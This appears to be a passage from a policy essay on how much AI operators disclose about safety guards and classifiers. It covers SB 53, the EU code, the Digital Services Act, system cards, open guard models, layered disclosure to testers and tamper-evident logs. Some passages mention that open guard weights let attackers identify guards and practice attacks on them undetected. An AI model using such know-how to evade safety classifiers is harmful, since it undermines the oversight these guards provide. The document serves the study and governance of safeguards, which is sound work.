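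The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to the nurse's problem, but it probably does not cover most refusals. When a service that stores users' content removes some of it or suspends an account for breaking the rules, it must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement includes the facts behind the decision, the rule involved, any use of automated means and how to appeal. A chatbot company might owe one if it closes an account or takes down a conversation that a user has shared publicly. The duty is hard to apply to a guard that blocks an answer, because the guard usually does not remove anything the user has stored. Even where the duty applies, the service has to disclose that software detected the content but does not have to name the product.

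| Rules | What the company publishes or tells users | What authorities receive | What the company can keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety |
| EU code | Summaries, where necessary | The framework and full model reports | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive business information |
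| Digital Services Act | Reasons for a restriction, to the affected user | Online platforms' statements, for a public database | The name and workings of the detection software |

None of these rules gives an ordinary tester a right to know which layer refused a request.

### What system cards reveal

SB 53 allows developers to put the required report in a system card, which many companies already publish with a new model. System cards vary in how much detail they give about guards. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 describes two guards meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and if so, a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer falls into a dangerous category. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 concentrates on tests of the model, while a separate report on the company's stricter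 safeguards describes the classifiers that check inputs and outputs.

An outsider can learn from these documents that guards exist, roughly how they work and which dangers they address. But neither company's account is enough to calculate what share of refusals in ordinary use comes from the guards. Developer documentation can be more useful, since Anthropic's stop reasons identify individual guard blocks. A tester who can see the stop reasons can do Zhang and colleagues' calculation without the company's logs.

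### Open guard models

Operators could avoid much of this by using guards that anyone can download and inspect. François and colleagues argue that openness improves safety because it allows independent scrutiny. They compare open safety tools with open security tools, which attackers can also use. According to the US government's cybersecurity agency, the general view in that field is that the benefits to defenders outweigh the harm, partly because attackers will often get the tools anyway.

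They also give a more practical reason. Some standard measures of a classifier need a score for each text, and closed services such as Azure's often do not supply one. An example is average precision, which tests whether a guard ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. Suppose a guard scores five texts as follows:

| Score | Text | Share of texts harmful so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Harmful | 1/1 |
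| 0.8 | Harmful | 2/2 |
| 0.6 | Harmless | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | Harmful | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | Harmless | 3/5 |

Average precision is the mean of the last column over the harmful texts only, or (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92. If the service returned only verdicts at a threshold of 0.7, the tester would learn that the guard caught two of the three harmful texts and wrongly blocked nothing. They could not tell that a threshold of 0.5 would catch the third but also block one harmless text. With an open guard, they can test every threshold.

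Operators who run an open guard themselves also decide when it changes, so an automatic update can't make last month's test results unreliable.

The argument for openness comes from a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University organized to promote open AI, and it relies more on experience with other software than on measurements of guards. Still, much of the independent evidence about how guards differ comes from guards that researchers could download.

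Guard models with open weights are also easier to identify and attack, because anyone can download the weights to run Yang and colleagues' identification test or to practice attacks undetected on their own copy.

An operator could compromise by modifying an open guard and keeping the changes private. Outsiders could then examine the original for general weaknesses, but their results might not apply to the modified version. Small changes also might not prevent identification, as with the Aegis guards. A guard's developer could instead keep the weights private and lend them to a few trusted testers, which would allow inspection without giving every attacker a copy to practice on.

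### Layered disclosure

An operator could publish the general design of its safety stack and give the details only to people who need them and have agreed to protect them.

| Audience | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Where guards act, what subjects they cover, their error rates and their share of refusals |
| Vetted testers | Names and versions of the components, settings, records for their own requests, and access with individual guards turned off |
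| Regulators | The same details, unredacted reports, and logs of serious incidents |

An attacker would learn fairly little from the public part. In the earlier example of 16 equally likely configurations, disclosing that there is an input guard removes about 0.4 of the attacker's 4 bits of uncertainty. Naming the product removes another 1.6, so it makes sense to give the name only to testers.

Anthropic described a version of this arrangement in a September 2025 post on its work with US and UK government testers. The company had given the testers models with and without safeguards, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores during testing. The testers found weaknesses that led Anthropic to change its safeguards.

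Testers given special access through a separate interface may not be testing what the public uses, which could lead to another argument like the one over election answers. The packet scrubber's proposed bypass for authorized hosts has the same drawback. For measurements of the public service, it would be better to let testers use ordinary accounts and identify themselves afterward. They could then submit the reference numbers from their responses, and the operator could look up which layer had refused each request. The operator would disclose only the records of the testers' own requests, so other users' conversations would stay private.

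A tester would still have to trust that the operator had not altered the log. The operator could make alterations detectable by publishing a hash of the log every day, similar to the hashes in JA3. An auditor with access to the whole log could later recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. This would reveal edits made after the hash was published, but not entries that were false from the start.

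### Who has to be trusted

Layered disclosure depends on the operator's honesty. A company that recognized a tester's accounts could apply stricter guards to them, or redact an embarrassing result as a security risk. SB 53 requires the company to keep the full text of a redacted document, but the redaction rule does not require it to give that text to the state. Someone with legal authority therefore has to ask for the text and be able to judge whether the redaction was necessary.

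*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a system in which companies design and disclose their own safeguards and government bodies check the companies' claims. It argues that California still has to strengthen its network of evaluators and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

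The SAFE AI Act, a proposed federal law, would depend less on what companies choose to send. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill was still a discussion draft in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators could examine a company's guards and logs directly, but they might come to depend on its staff for help and explanations.

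Testers have to keep the details secret, and this gets harder as their number grows. If each of 20 organizations had a 2 percent chance of leaking a guard's identity in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. An operator should therefore expect the identity to leak eventually. Giving only a few testers access would lower the risk, but if the operator chose them, it would also have more control over who examines its work. A public registry like California's could help if the state enforces its standards for independence.

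The Federation of American Scientists describes a federal executive order under which security officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Participating developers give the government access to models that meet the classified threshold for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets this threshold and makes the final decision on which models meet it, so outsiders cannot check whether the agency has applied it correctly.

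The public will see only a small part of what California collects. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain anonymized, combined figures and omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, so readers may learn that safeguards failed without learning which developer was responsible for them.
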